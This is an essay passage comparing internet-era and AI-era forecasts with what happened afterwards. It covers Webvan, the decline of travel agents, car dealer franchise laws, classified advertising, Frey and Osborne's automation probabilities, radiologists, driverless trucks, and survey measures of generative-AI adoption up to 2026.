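Online orders for books were easier to fill than orders for groceries. A worker could pack two books in a minute or two, but a weekly shop might be 50 items, some of them frozen. The bookseller handed its parcel to a carrier that was already delivering other firms' parcels on the same street, and the customer paid the postage. The grocer's van carried only the grocer's orders and had to arrive when someone was at home. Books also gained more from going online, because Amazon could list four million titles, while a large bookshop could stock only about 150,000.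 Even so, Amazon lost $1.4 billion in 2000 and did not make an annual profit until 2003.

By the end of 2000 Webvan was probably covering the direct cost of each order, but it had too few orders. Its oldest warehouse, in Oakland, averaged 2,160 a day, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and needed about 3,000 to break even. The average customer ordered less than twice in three months, and about half of those who tried the service never came back. With customers ordering that rarely, each warehouse would have needed more than 360,000 active customers to reach 8,000 orders a day. Webvan had about 750,000 across its seven remaining areas when it closed in July 2001.

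Webvan lost $144.6 million in 1999 and $453.3 million in 2000, according to GlobeSt's *Webvan Group Drives Off Into Sunset* (2001). Supermarket News reported that it lost $120.2 million on sales of $87.4 million in the third quarter of 2000. By March 2001, the shares held by outsiders were worth about $44.8 million, according to Webvan's *Form 10-K/A* (2001).

Investors could have done most of this arithmetic in 1999. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, even a warehouse running at its full 8,000 orders would spend nearly 10% of sales on delivery, an expense supermarkets don't have, and supermarkets typically earn only 1% or 2% of sales in profit. In August 2000 an article in strategy+business used a model to project that by 2004 annual online sales of physical goods would reach $14 million per square mile in New York but only about $1 million in most big cities, to be shared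 among all the delivery firms. The article also estimated that Kozmo, which delivered videos and snacks, was spending about $10 to deliver a $15 order.

The British chain Tesco ran a profitable online grocery business in the same years, as Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco* discusses. Its staff picked orders from the shelves of existing shops and it charged for delivery, so it had little to lose if demand was low.

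### Which middlemen lost their place

Many enthusiasts expected disintermediation, the removal of middlemen such as dealers, agents and wholesalers from a trade. It happened very unevenly.

Travel agents lost their main income first. American airlines had paid them 10% of the price of a domestic ticket. In February 1995 Delta capped the payment at $50 for a return trip, and its rivals followed. The rate fell to 8% in 1997 and 5% in 1999. In 2002 the big airlines stopped paying a standard commission, so agents earned nothing on a ticket unless the customer paid a fee. The number of employed travel agents fell from about 124,000 in 2000 to about 70,000 in 2010.

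Airlines began cutting travel agents' commissions before any airline sold tickets on a website. The internet let them finish the process because they no longer needed agents to reach customers. A ticket was a record in the airline's computer, a few large airlines set the commission, and no law stopped them from cutting it. In 2004 travel booking firms took 22% of their revenue online, the highest share of any service industry that the Census Bureau surveyed. Many of those sales went to new middlemen such as Expedia.

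Home buyers took to the internet quickly, but estate agents largely kept their fees. By 2010 about nine in ten American buyers used the internet in their search. According to the consultancy REAL Trends, the average commission fell only from 6.1% of the sale price in 1991 to about 5.1% in the mid-2000s. House prices roughly doubled between 1995 and 2005, so agents earned far more per sale.

Agents owed this to their control of the multiple listing services, local databases in which they share the homes they have for sale. An owner usually had to hire an agent to list a home there, and the seller's agent used the listing to offer part of the commission to whichever agent brought a buyer. A seller who offered less risked having buyers' agents show the house less often. Panle Jia Barwick, Parag Pathak and Maisy Wong (2017) studied sales in the Boston area and found that homes with lower commissions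 were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to do so. The agents' national association adopted rules that let brokers keep their listings off rivals' websites. The Justice Department sued over this in 2005 and settled in 2008. The share of sellers who did without an agent fell from 14% in 2003 to 9% in 2010, whereas disintermediation would have raised it.

### Cars and the franchise laws

Car dealers are the clearest case of regulation affecting the order in which the internet transformed sectors. In *The Economy and the Internet*, Rivlin and Litan (2001) summarised a forecast by Charles Fine and Daniel Raff that the car trade would have far fewer dealers and salespeople, and that factories would build cars to customers' orders, as Dell did with computers. Analysts at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2000 that building to order and selling direct could save 8.6% of a car's price, or about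 $2,200 on a $26,000 car, partly because dealers would keep fewer unsold cars.

The obstacle was state laws that protected car dealers. Early carmakers had signed up independent local dealers, who paid for their own showrooms. During the Depression, manufacturers pressed dealers to take cars they could not sell and could end their contracts at short notice. Dealers had businesses and votes in every district, and from the 1930s they persuaded state legislatures to protect them. By the late 1990s, most states barred manufacturers with franchised dealers from selling new cars directly to the public. Many also let dealers object to a new dealership of the same brand nearby and required manufacturers to show good cause before dropping a dealer.

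In Texas, Ford listed used cars from its rental and leasing business on a website at fixed prices. A customer could have a car sent to a local dealer, who completed the sale. In 1999 the state's vehicle regulator charged Ford with acting as a dealer, which Texas law barred carmakers from doing. Ford sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld the law. A law that stopped Ford from selling used cars online with a dealer's help would also have stopped a carmaker from selling new ones without a dealer.

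Internet firms therefore worked through the dealers. Autobytel, founded in 1995, passed buyers' requests to dealers, who paid for the referrals. Fiona Scott Morton, Florian Zettelmeyer and Jorge Silva-Risso (2001) found that its customers in California paid about 2% less than other buyers, or roughly $450 a car, a fifth of the saving that Goldman Sachs had thought possible.

The bankruptcies of 2009 show how much the state laws had limited dealership closures. General Motors spent about $1 billion compensating dealers when it closed its Oldsmobile brand earlier in the decade. In 2009 a federal bankruptcy court, which could override the state laws, let Chrysler end 789 dealers' contracts, about a quarter of its network, within weeks. The United States had about 22,000 new-car dealerships in 2000, almost 21,000 in 2008 and about 18,500 in 2010, so most of the decline came from the bankruptcies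 and the recession, not from websites.

The laws protecting American car dealers may not fully explain why carmakers kept selling through them. Britain had no comparable protection. The Korean maker Daewoo sold directly to the public there from 1995 and won about 1% of the market, but established manufacturers mostly kept their dealers, who also took trade-ins, gave test drives and did repairs. Tesla later succeeded with direct sales, but it had started without dealers. The laws clearly stopped American carmakers from finding out whether direct sales would work for them. Forecasters could have read the laws in 2001, yet Rivlin and Litan reported the forecast of far fewer dealers without mentioning them.

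### Eight sectors in 2001

Rivlin and Litan, economists at the Brookings Institution, asked specialists to estimate what the internet would do to productivity in eight sectors. The specialists looked at the most advanced firms in each sector and projected how far the others would catch up over about five years. Cisco, which made network equipment, estimated its own savings at more than 5% of costs, so Andrew McAfee assumed that manufacturing as a whole would save 1% to 2%.

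| Sector | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Costs 1–2% lower in five years | Productivity grew quickly, but nobody can isolate the internet's part |
| Health insurance claims | $20 billion a year saved | Most claims became electronic, with no visible fall in administrative costs |
| Cars | Costs 11% lower at the makers, far fewer dealers | About 17% fewer dealers by 2010 |
| Retail | Unlikely to pass 10% online in the foreseeable future | Passed 10% around 2019 |

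CIOL put total savings at $125 billion to $251 billion a year, or 1.25% to 2.5% of an economy of about $10 trillion. Spread over five years, that gives the estimate in Rivlin's *The "New Economy"* of 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Productivity growth did stay high until about 2005. Rivlin, who warned that economists had "abysmal track records" at this kind of prediction, expected very little of the gain to come from selling to consumers online, and she was right for the period she was forecasting.

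Litan and Rivlin's *Beyond the Dot.coms* (2001) was weakest in its ranking of sectors. They thought the internet's greatest effect might come in "old economy" fields such as health care and government, because of the waste there. Processing a paper insurance claim cost $10 to $15, while a web-based one might cost a few cents. But their method assumed that ordinary firms would copy the best ones, and they expected competition to make them do so. Hospitals and government offices face less competitive pressure than almost anyone, as became clear later when hospitals needed subsidies to adopt electronic records.

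### Music and classified advertising

The eight sectors did not include music or newspapers, though by 2010 recorded music had lost about half its revenue and newspapers about 40% of theirs. The music figures below come from the Recording Industry Association of America and the others from the Newspaper Association of America.

| American revenue, $ billion | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | 14.6 (1999) | 7.0 |
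| Newspapers: classified advertising | 19.6 | 5.6 |
| Newspapers: other print advertising | 29.1 | 17.2 |
| Newspapers: online advertising | very little | 3.0 |
| Newspapers: sales to readers | 10.5 | 10.0 |

Forecasters had expected music to be easy to sell online, and shops such as Amazon did sell CDs there early on. They were right that people would adopt online music but did not foresee what would happen to revenue. Napster, which let people copy songs from one another's computers for free, appeared in June 1999. Courts had stopped it by July 2001, but similar services replaced it. In December 2001, Rivlin and Litan still mentioned music mainly as a source of possible savings, saying that better copyright protection would encourage firms to distribute it online and cut their costs.

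Economists disagree about how much of record companies' lost revenue to blame on copying. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf (2007) compared downloads with album sales and found an effect close to zero, while Stan Liebowitz and most other researchers on the question found a substantial one. Legal sales of single songs also cut revenue. Record companies had depended on selling whole albums, but from 2003 Apple's iTunes shop sold single songs for 99 cents, so a listener who wanted three songs from a $15 album could buy just those for $2.97.

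Newspapers also depended on a bundle, in their case of news and advertising. Stoll had written that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and the enthusiasts replied that people would read the news on screens. Both sides were thinking about readers, who provided less than a fifth of newspapers' income in 2000. Classified advertisements for jobs, cars and homes provided a third. They were cheap to print, and advertisers in a city with one main paper had nowhere else to place them. A searchable website suits such advertisements better, and Craigslist, which began in San Francisco in 1995, let people post most of them free. Classified revenue fell by 71% in ten years, other print advertising by 41%, and revenue from readers by only 5%. The recession of 2008–2009 deepened the fall in advertising but does not explain why classifieds fell so much further.

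Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu (2014) compared newspapers before and after Craigslist reached their cities. Newspapers that had relied heavily on classified ads cut their rates for them by about 21% relative to other papers, raised their subscription prices by about 3% and saw their circulation fall by about 4%. Seamans and Zhu estimated that people who placed classified ads saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. American newsrooms employed about 56,000 journalists in 2001 and 41,500 in 2010.

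A few people foresaw this danger. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote in 1964 that classified advertisements and stock-market prices were "the bedrock of the press", and that the press would fold if people found another easy source for them. Publishers knew it too. In 1995 six large American papers put their job advertisements on a joint website, CareerPath. Knight-Ridder, which owned one of the six, also invested in Webvan. But on the web a job advertisement could appear on any of dozens of sites, so publishers could no longer charge as much as they had when theirs was the only paper in town.

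## Trucks, radiology and routine work: AI forecasts made before 2022

In the early 2010s computers began to do things that nobody had managed to program step by step. IBM's Watson beat champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and a year later a Google system learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos without anyone telling it what a cat was. Both relied on machine learning, in which a program finds its own rules in large numbers of examples. Forecasters of AI ranked occupations, whereas forecasters of the internet had mostly ranked industries. Until about 2022 the best-known AI forecasters broadly agreed on the order. They expected machines to replace drivers, clerks and factory workers first, and artists, writers and programmers last, if at all.

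### Seventy labels and 702 occupations

The most influential ranking appeared in *The Future of Employment* (2013), by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey, who studied the economics of work, and Michael Osborne, who worked on machine learning. They argued that computers could now learn almost any task for which enough data existed, with three exceptions: handling irregular objects in untidy places, creative work, and work that depends on understanding other people.

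Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne read the official descriptions of 70 American occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers. They marked an occupation 1 if the best equipment of the time could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They chose only occupations they felt sure about. Cashiers, bus drivers and paralegals got a 1, while surgeons, lawyers and waiters got a 0.

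To extend the labels to 702 occupations, they used nine ratings from the same government database, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model learned how the ratings of the 70 occupations went with their labels. It then gave every occupation a score, f, which is higher the more its ratings resemble those of the jobs marked 1, and converted the score into a probability:

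probability of automation = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of automation. Heavy truck drivers had a probability of 79%, a score of about 1.3, and writers had 3.8%, a score of about −3.2. The researchers had labelled waiters as safe, but the model put their probability at 94% because their ratings were so similar to those of automatable jobs.

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers in 2010, or about 65 million people, were in occupations with more than a 70% chance of being computerised. They thought computers could take over this work in "perhaps a decade or two", starting with most transport workers, office support staff and production workers. They expected progress to slow after that until engineers solved the problems of creativity and social intelligence, so managers, teachers, artists and scientists looked safe.

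Frey and Osborne tested the model by hiding half of the 70 labels and predicting them from the other half, 100 times. Given one occupation marked 1 and another marked 0, the model scored the right one higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the researchers' labels were consistent, but they could still have been wrong. If the researchers underestimated how soon computers would learn to write, the model spread that error to every occupation that needs originality.

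Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance. Other people repeated their 47% figure without its conditions, as had happened with RAND's $81 billion estimate for health records. Even Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2022), in a careful review of such claims, described it as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47%.

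### The objection about tasks

Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and a machine may do some of them without eliminating the job. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* (2016), used a survey that asked workers which tasks they did. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation varied with those tasks, then predicted a probability for each worker. Only 9% of American workers had a probability of 70% or more. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a probability of 98%, but only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For shop assistants, the figures were 92% and 4%.

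The 9% estimate is less reliable than it seems. Arntz and her co-authors started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so they relied on the Oxford group's judgement of what machines could do. Their method also pulls extreme values towards the middle, which leaves fewer workers above the fixed 70% threshold. In 2017 the accountancy firm PwC analysed the same survey with a different statistical model and got 38%.

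A decade later, Frey and Osborne replied in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023) that a list of tasks can make a doomed job look safe. They gave the example of lamplighters, who lost their work because electric street lamps didn't need anyone to light them, even though nobody had built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamp post.

Their own ranking had made this mistake with travel agents. It gave them only a 10% chance of automation, although airline websites had already helped to cut their numbers by more than two-fifths in ten years. The ratings described an agent's work with customers well enough, but could not measure whether customers were willing to book for themselves.

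### What employment did next

Handel looked at occupations that writers on automation had said were threatened by it, and compared employment in them before and after the forecasts. The table lists some of his figures beside Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 342,000 | 137,000 | −60% |
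| Cashiers | 97% | 3.55 million | 3.60 million | +1% |
| Paralegals | 94% | 302,000 | 338,000 | +12% |
| Labourers and freight handlers | 85% | 2.32 million | 2.99 million | +29% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | 1.80 million | 2.03 million | +13% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | 427,000 | 214,000 | −50% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 51,000 | 77,000 | +52% |
| Lawyers | 3.5% | 759,000 | 814,000 | +7% |
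| All occupations | | 150.9 million | 162.8 million | +8% |

The probabilities do little to predict which of these jobs grew. The forecast for telemarketers appears correct, but do-not-call registers and caller ID reduced those jobs more than AI did. The Bureau's researchers attribute the fall in programmers mostly to firms moving the work abroad. Online shopping, an older technology, probably created many of the new jobs for freight handlers.

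The period starts five years before the forecast and ends only six years after it, and the sample is small. The ranking did better in a wider comparison by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez (2021) of the OECD, which covered 21 countries between 2012 and 2019 and used a later measure of risk that builds on the same 70 labels. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. So the ranking gave some indication of which jobs would grow slowly, but high-risk jobs as a group did not shrink.

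The two decades that Frey and Osborne allowed for their forecast end in about 2033. In *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total American employment to grow from 170.0 million in 2024 to 175.2 million in 2034. It expects office support to lose 762,000 jobs, or 3.9%, and production work to lose 1.1%. Frey and Osborne put both groups in the first wave, but these expected losses are far smaller than their forecast implied.

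The Bureau's projections can also be badly wrong. Between 2008 and 2018, employment of programmers fell by 41%, when the Bureau had projected a 3% fall, and employment of surgeons fell by 30%, when it had projected a 17% rise. The Bureau's method relies heavily on past trends, so its projections would probably be slow to reflect a sharp break caused by AI.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected software to interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel said in 2017 that radiologists would soon be out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025).

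The ten years ended in November 2026, and the United States has more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Handel counts 36,493 treating patients in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019, using American Medical Association records. The Neiman Institute, a radiology research body, counted 37,482 who treated Medicare patients in 2023. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* describes their numbers as growing steadily. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Vacancy rates were the highest ever, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015.

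Hinton was right that radiology would be an early user of AI. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices. Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some form, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients*. Some models have beaten specialists on test sets, including one from 2017 that was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

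These models do less well in hospitals. Most do one task on one kind of image, such as checking a chest scan for a lung nodule, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Developers often test a model on data from a single hospital, and its accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at another with different equipment.

Law and insurance restrict how hospitals can use even an accurate model. The FDA has an easier regulatory route for software that assists a doctor, who still reads the scan and signs the report. Makers of software that works alone must also prove that it will reject any image it can't reliably judge. One of the few products that work alone checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It is limited to adults with no earlier diagnosis of such damage, and it rejects photographs with glare or poor focus.

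Liability is also an obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed doctor has checked. A hospital that let uninsured software sign its reports would bear the liability itself. The eye-screening company avoided this problem by promising to pay for damage its software causes.

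Payment rules have both discouraged and encouraged the use of software to read scans. Health insurers have been reluctant to pay for readings that no doctor has done. But from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with the help of an early version of cancer-detection software, and by 2010 they were using such software for about 74% of mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics found that the clinics with the software ordered 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Subsidies for electronic health records also led to quick adoption without the expected benefit.

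Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers who followed radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 found that the radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. Growing demand for scans can also take up the time that software saves. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans much faster, and the typical wait for an X-ray report on an emergency patient who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors then ordered more scans, and the number per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

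If software did all the reading and the other 64% of the work stayed the same for each scan, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once the number of scans had risen by 56%. That is less than the increase from 2000 to 2008. This calculation understates the risk to radiologists who work from home and read scans nearly all day. Demand also may not keep rising at that rate.

The evidence for replacement is better in breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, so software can replace one of them without working alone. In a Swedish trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) found that AI support cut the number of readings by 44% without missing more cancers. The head of New York City's public hospitals has said that AI could already replace many radiologists. But the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Knowable Magazine's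 *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026) that software makes some mistakes people would not, so someone has to judge when to trust it.

Hinton's forecast about accuracy has held up for some kinds of scan. His 2016 advice to stop training radiologists assumed that accuracy alone would determine whether they were still needed. Much of the evidence against that assumption was already public. The time study was four years old, and hospitals had spent 15 years learning that detection software could do well in trials but disappoint in practice.

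### Driverless trucks

In October 2016 a truck fitted with self-driving equipment by Otto, a company Uber had just bought, carried a load of beer about 120 miles along a Colorado motorway while its driver sat in the sleeping compartment. Two months later President Obama's economic advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 1.3 to 1.7 million heavy truck driving jobs. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, said that driverless trucks could cut demand for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50% to 70% by 2030.

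Regular driverless freight on American public motorways began in the spring of 2025, when Aurora started running trucks between Dallas and Houston, more than eight years after the beer run. Aurora soon put an employee back in the driver's seat as an observer at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though the software still did the driving. Its trucks had covered about 250,000 miles this way by early 2026, and the company aimed to have hundreds of them by the end of the year. Kodiak, another company, hauls sand with driverless trucks in the oilfields of west Texas, largely on private roads.

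The Forum's forecast will almost certainly be wrong for the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million heavy truck drivers in 2024, so to halve that number by 2030, driverless trucks would have to do the work of 1.1 million people. That would take some 550,000 trucks, because federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel and a truck with no driver can run about twice as long each day. Americans buy roughly a quarter of a million new heavy trucks a year, so more than half of those sold from 2027 to 2030 would have to be driverless.

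Forecasters had a good reason to put trucks early. A motorway has no traffic lights and few pedestrians, so most of its miles are easier to drive than a city street. The difficulty lies in the few miles with a tyre in the lane at night, an overturned car, or a police officer waving traffic onto the hard shoulder. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out how hard it is to show that a vehicle handles these safely. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is:

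chance of no fatal crash = e^(−rN)

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so a fleet would have to drive farther than that without one to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Otto's 120 miles provided no evidence on this question, and Aurora's 250,000 are less than a thousandth of the distance. Developers therefore also rely on simulations, staged tests and records of lesser crashes, which are common enough to measure sooner.

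Mistakes are also more dangerous in a heavy truck. A loaded truck of 80,000 pounds at 65 miles an hour has about 100 times the kinetic energy of a 5,000-pound taxi at 25. If the taxi's software can't handle a situation, the taxi can usually stop at the kerb, but a truck that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. This helps explain why Waymo's driverless taxis were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week while driverless freight was still on its first few routes. Osborne gave the general reason in the University of Oxford's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (2023), saying that in the physical world "we can't accept mistakes".

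Several companies ran out of money or gave up on self-driving trucks. Uber closed its truck unit in 2018, the start-up Starsky failed in 2020, and Waymo suspended its truck work in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

The surviving companies operated where state law allowed them to. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let companies run vehicles without a driver and stopped cities from banning them. California, which has the country's busiest container ports, barred driverless vehicles above about 10,000 pounds. Its regulators did not publish a draft rule to allow them until August 2024, and formally proposed one in April 2025. Driverless trucks save the most on long journeys, many of which cross state lines. Congress could have set one national rule, but the driverless-vehicle bill that the House passed in 2017 excluded heavy trucks, and the Senate never passed it.

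Small federal rules mattered too. When a truck breaks down, its driver must put warning triangles on the road within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do. Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Regulators refused in late 2024 but granted Aurora a temporary waiver in October 2025.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation and California's rules were available to forecasters in 2017. Frey and Osborne had mentioned in 2013 that states would need to change their laws, but declined to predict how fast. Forecasters also often quoted a figure of three million drivers, which, as Handel notes, included people who deliver parcels and sell goods from vans. Many heavy trucks, such as cement mixers, never make the long motorway trips that suit the software best.

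### Why writing came before driving

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would match people at particular tasks. The median forecasts were about 2021 for folding laundry, 2026 for writing a high-school essay, 2027 for driving a truck and 2049 for writing a bestselling book. By the end of 2022 ChatGPT was writing passable school essays, but no robot could fold clothes as quickly as a shop assistant. A research robot at Berkeley had folded towels in 2010.

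The roboticist Hans Moravec had warned in 1988 that computers could more easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. People find walking easier than arithmetic or writing essays because evolution has had a very long time to make walking easy for them.

Frey and Osborne's model used ratings that reflect how difficult tasks are for humans. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb rates low and open-heart surgery rates high. Occupations the model rated high-risk averaged 36 for manual dexterity and 32 for originality, while low-risk occupations averaged 22 and 51. In effect, the model rated original work as protected and most manual work as exposed, so a machine that could write would have seemed further away than one that could stack shelves.

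They also argued that creative work was safe because programming a computer to write a good story would require a clear statement of what makes a story good, and people disagree about that. Later systems didn't need such a definition. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of books, articles and websites, where the text supplies the correct answer for each guess. Companies then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which works even if the raters can't explain their taste.

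This method needs many examples. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2023 that reading the text used to train a language model would take a thousand human lifetimes. People had put that text online for other reasons, along with millions of computer programs and captioned pictures that could train image generators. No such archive existed for touch and movement. When more than 20 institutions pooled their recordings of robots at work in 2023, they had about one million movements, and each had to be recorded on a real robot.

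Mistakes also do less harm on a screen, where a writer can discard a bad draft and a programmer can test code before anyone relies on it. Software that writes text and code was therefore useful while it was still often wrong. Almost all the evidence on whether it has reduced the number of writers and programmers dates from after 2022.

Frey and Osborne admitted in 2023 that they had "firmly believed" creative and social work would stay safe from automation unless AI made major leaps. They then suggested that language models might already be near their limit because developers were running short of text and computing power, but the models kept improving quickly.

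The 2013 paper came close to predicting what happened to coding. It said that large databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to a person's specification better than human programmers. But none of the nine ratings measured how much of an occupation's past work was available for a machine to learn from, and the model gave software application developers a 4.2% chance of automation.

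## Generative AI: predicted exposure and measured use, 2023–2026

In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave writers a 3.8% chance of automation. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues) gave them an exposure score of 82.5%, near the top of its ranking of occupations. An exposure score is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could in principle do or speed up, so a high score can mean that the technology will help workers, replace them, or do some of each.

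Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The fourth, Daniel Rock, had helped describe the productivity J-curve. The four researchers did not forecast when firms would adopt the technology, but economists have since used their scores and similar ones to predict which jobs it will affect first.

### Scoring one occupation

The researchers started from the government database that Frey and Osborne had also used, which lists 19,265 tasks for 1,016 occupations. Raters gave each task one of three labels:

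- Direct exposure: with a chatbot, a worker could do the task at least as well in half the time or less. Summarising a document of medium length is an example.
- Exposure with added software: a chatbot alone would not halve the time, but a program built around one could, for instance by searching a firm's own records.
- No exposure: neither would halve the time.

The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had already reviewed model answers for OpenAI. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, labelled the same tasks separately. To get an occupation's score, the researchers counted each directly exposed task as one and each task that needed added software as a half, because firms would have to pay for the software:

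exposure score = (directly exposed tasks + ½ × tasks that need added software) / all tasks

Human raters gave their highest score to survey researchers, who write questionnaires and analyse the answers. The published figures are 75.0% for direct exposure alone and 84.4% for the full formula. These figures fit a list of 16 tasks in which 12 are directly exposed, three need added software and count half, and one is not exposed, since (12 + 1.5) / 16 is 84.4%. Assuming firms build all the necessary software, the three tasks count in full and the score is 94%.

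The researchers also gave an occupation's core tasks double weight in most of their analysis. If the one unexposed task were the only core task, the score for survey researchers would fall to 79%.

A sector's score is the average of its workers' scores. If a sector had 30 office staff with a score of 50% and 70 dishwashers with a score of zero, its score would be 15%. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and short-order cooks. Occupations that depend on programming and writing scored high. Data processing, other information services and hospitals were among the highest-ranked industries, and manufacturing, farming and mining were among the lowest.

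The labels were more reliable about what AI might eventually do than about what chatbots could already do. People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks about whether a chatbot alone was enough, but chance would have produced about 75% agreement because each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks. They agreed on 82% of tasks about whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

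### Counting the users

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nine-tenths. Below, the Census Bureau's survey figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the Ramp and McKinsey figures come from Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The figures for workers come from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and those for executives come from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Ramp handles other firms' card payments and expenses.

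| Who | What counts as use | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms, Census Bureau survey | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Over 85,000 American firms, Ramp payment records | Paying for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| American workers | Generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
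| 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, McKinsey survey | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | nearly 90% |

Firm size explains much of the range. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ about 27% of workers, according to Allen. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

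The Census Bureau's figures also depend on the wording of its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and then it changed this to "any of its business functions", so figures from before and after the change cannot be compared. Since October 2026 the questionnaire has called the technology "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have had little effect, since the share of firms using AI was 24.6% in the last survey before it and 24.2% in the first one after.

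The next table ranks sectors by the Census Bureau's measure. The spring figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), except the health care figure, which comes from Kent Applied. The December figures come from Allen's paper, with the manufacturing figure derived from growth rates Allen reports.

| Sector | Firms using AI | When |
|---|---|---|
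| Information (software, publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications) | 39.7% | spring 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | spring 2026 |
| Professional and technical services | about 33% | December 2025 |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% | spring 2026 |
| All firms | 19.8% | spring 2026 |
| Retail | about 14% | spring 2026 |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | December 2025 |

AI use by sector roughly follows the order that the exposure scores implied, with information at the top and physical work at the bottom. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports national results from the same survey, with education among the leading sectors and agriculture, transport and construction behind. Within sectors, large firms are well ahead of smaller ones in using AI. Poets&Quants for Undergrads reports that 77% of the largest information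 firms use it.

The order below the top two is different in Ramp's payment records. Information and finance lead, followed by manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and hotels and restaurants, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's customers may not be typical of their industries. Its records also leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, and many doctors probably get AI through such software.

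### Where the scores missed

Comparing whole sectors is an easy test of the exposure scores, because almost any method would rank software firms above farms. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) makes a harder comparison, using four rounds of a national survey between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers gave their exact occupation, saw its ten most important tasks, and said which of these they regularly did and which they had used generative AI for. Their answers give the share of people doing each task who used AI for it.

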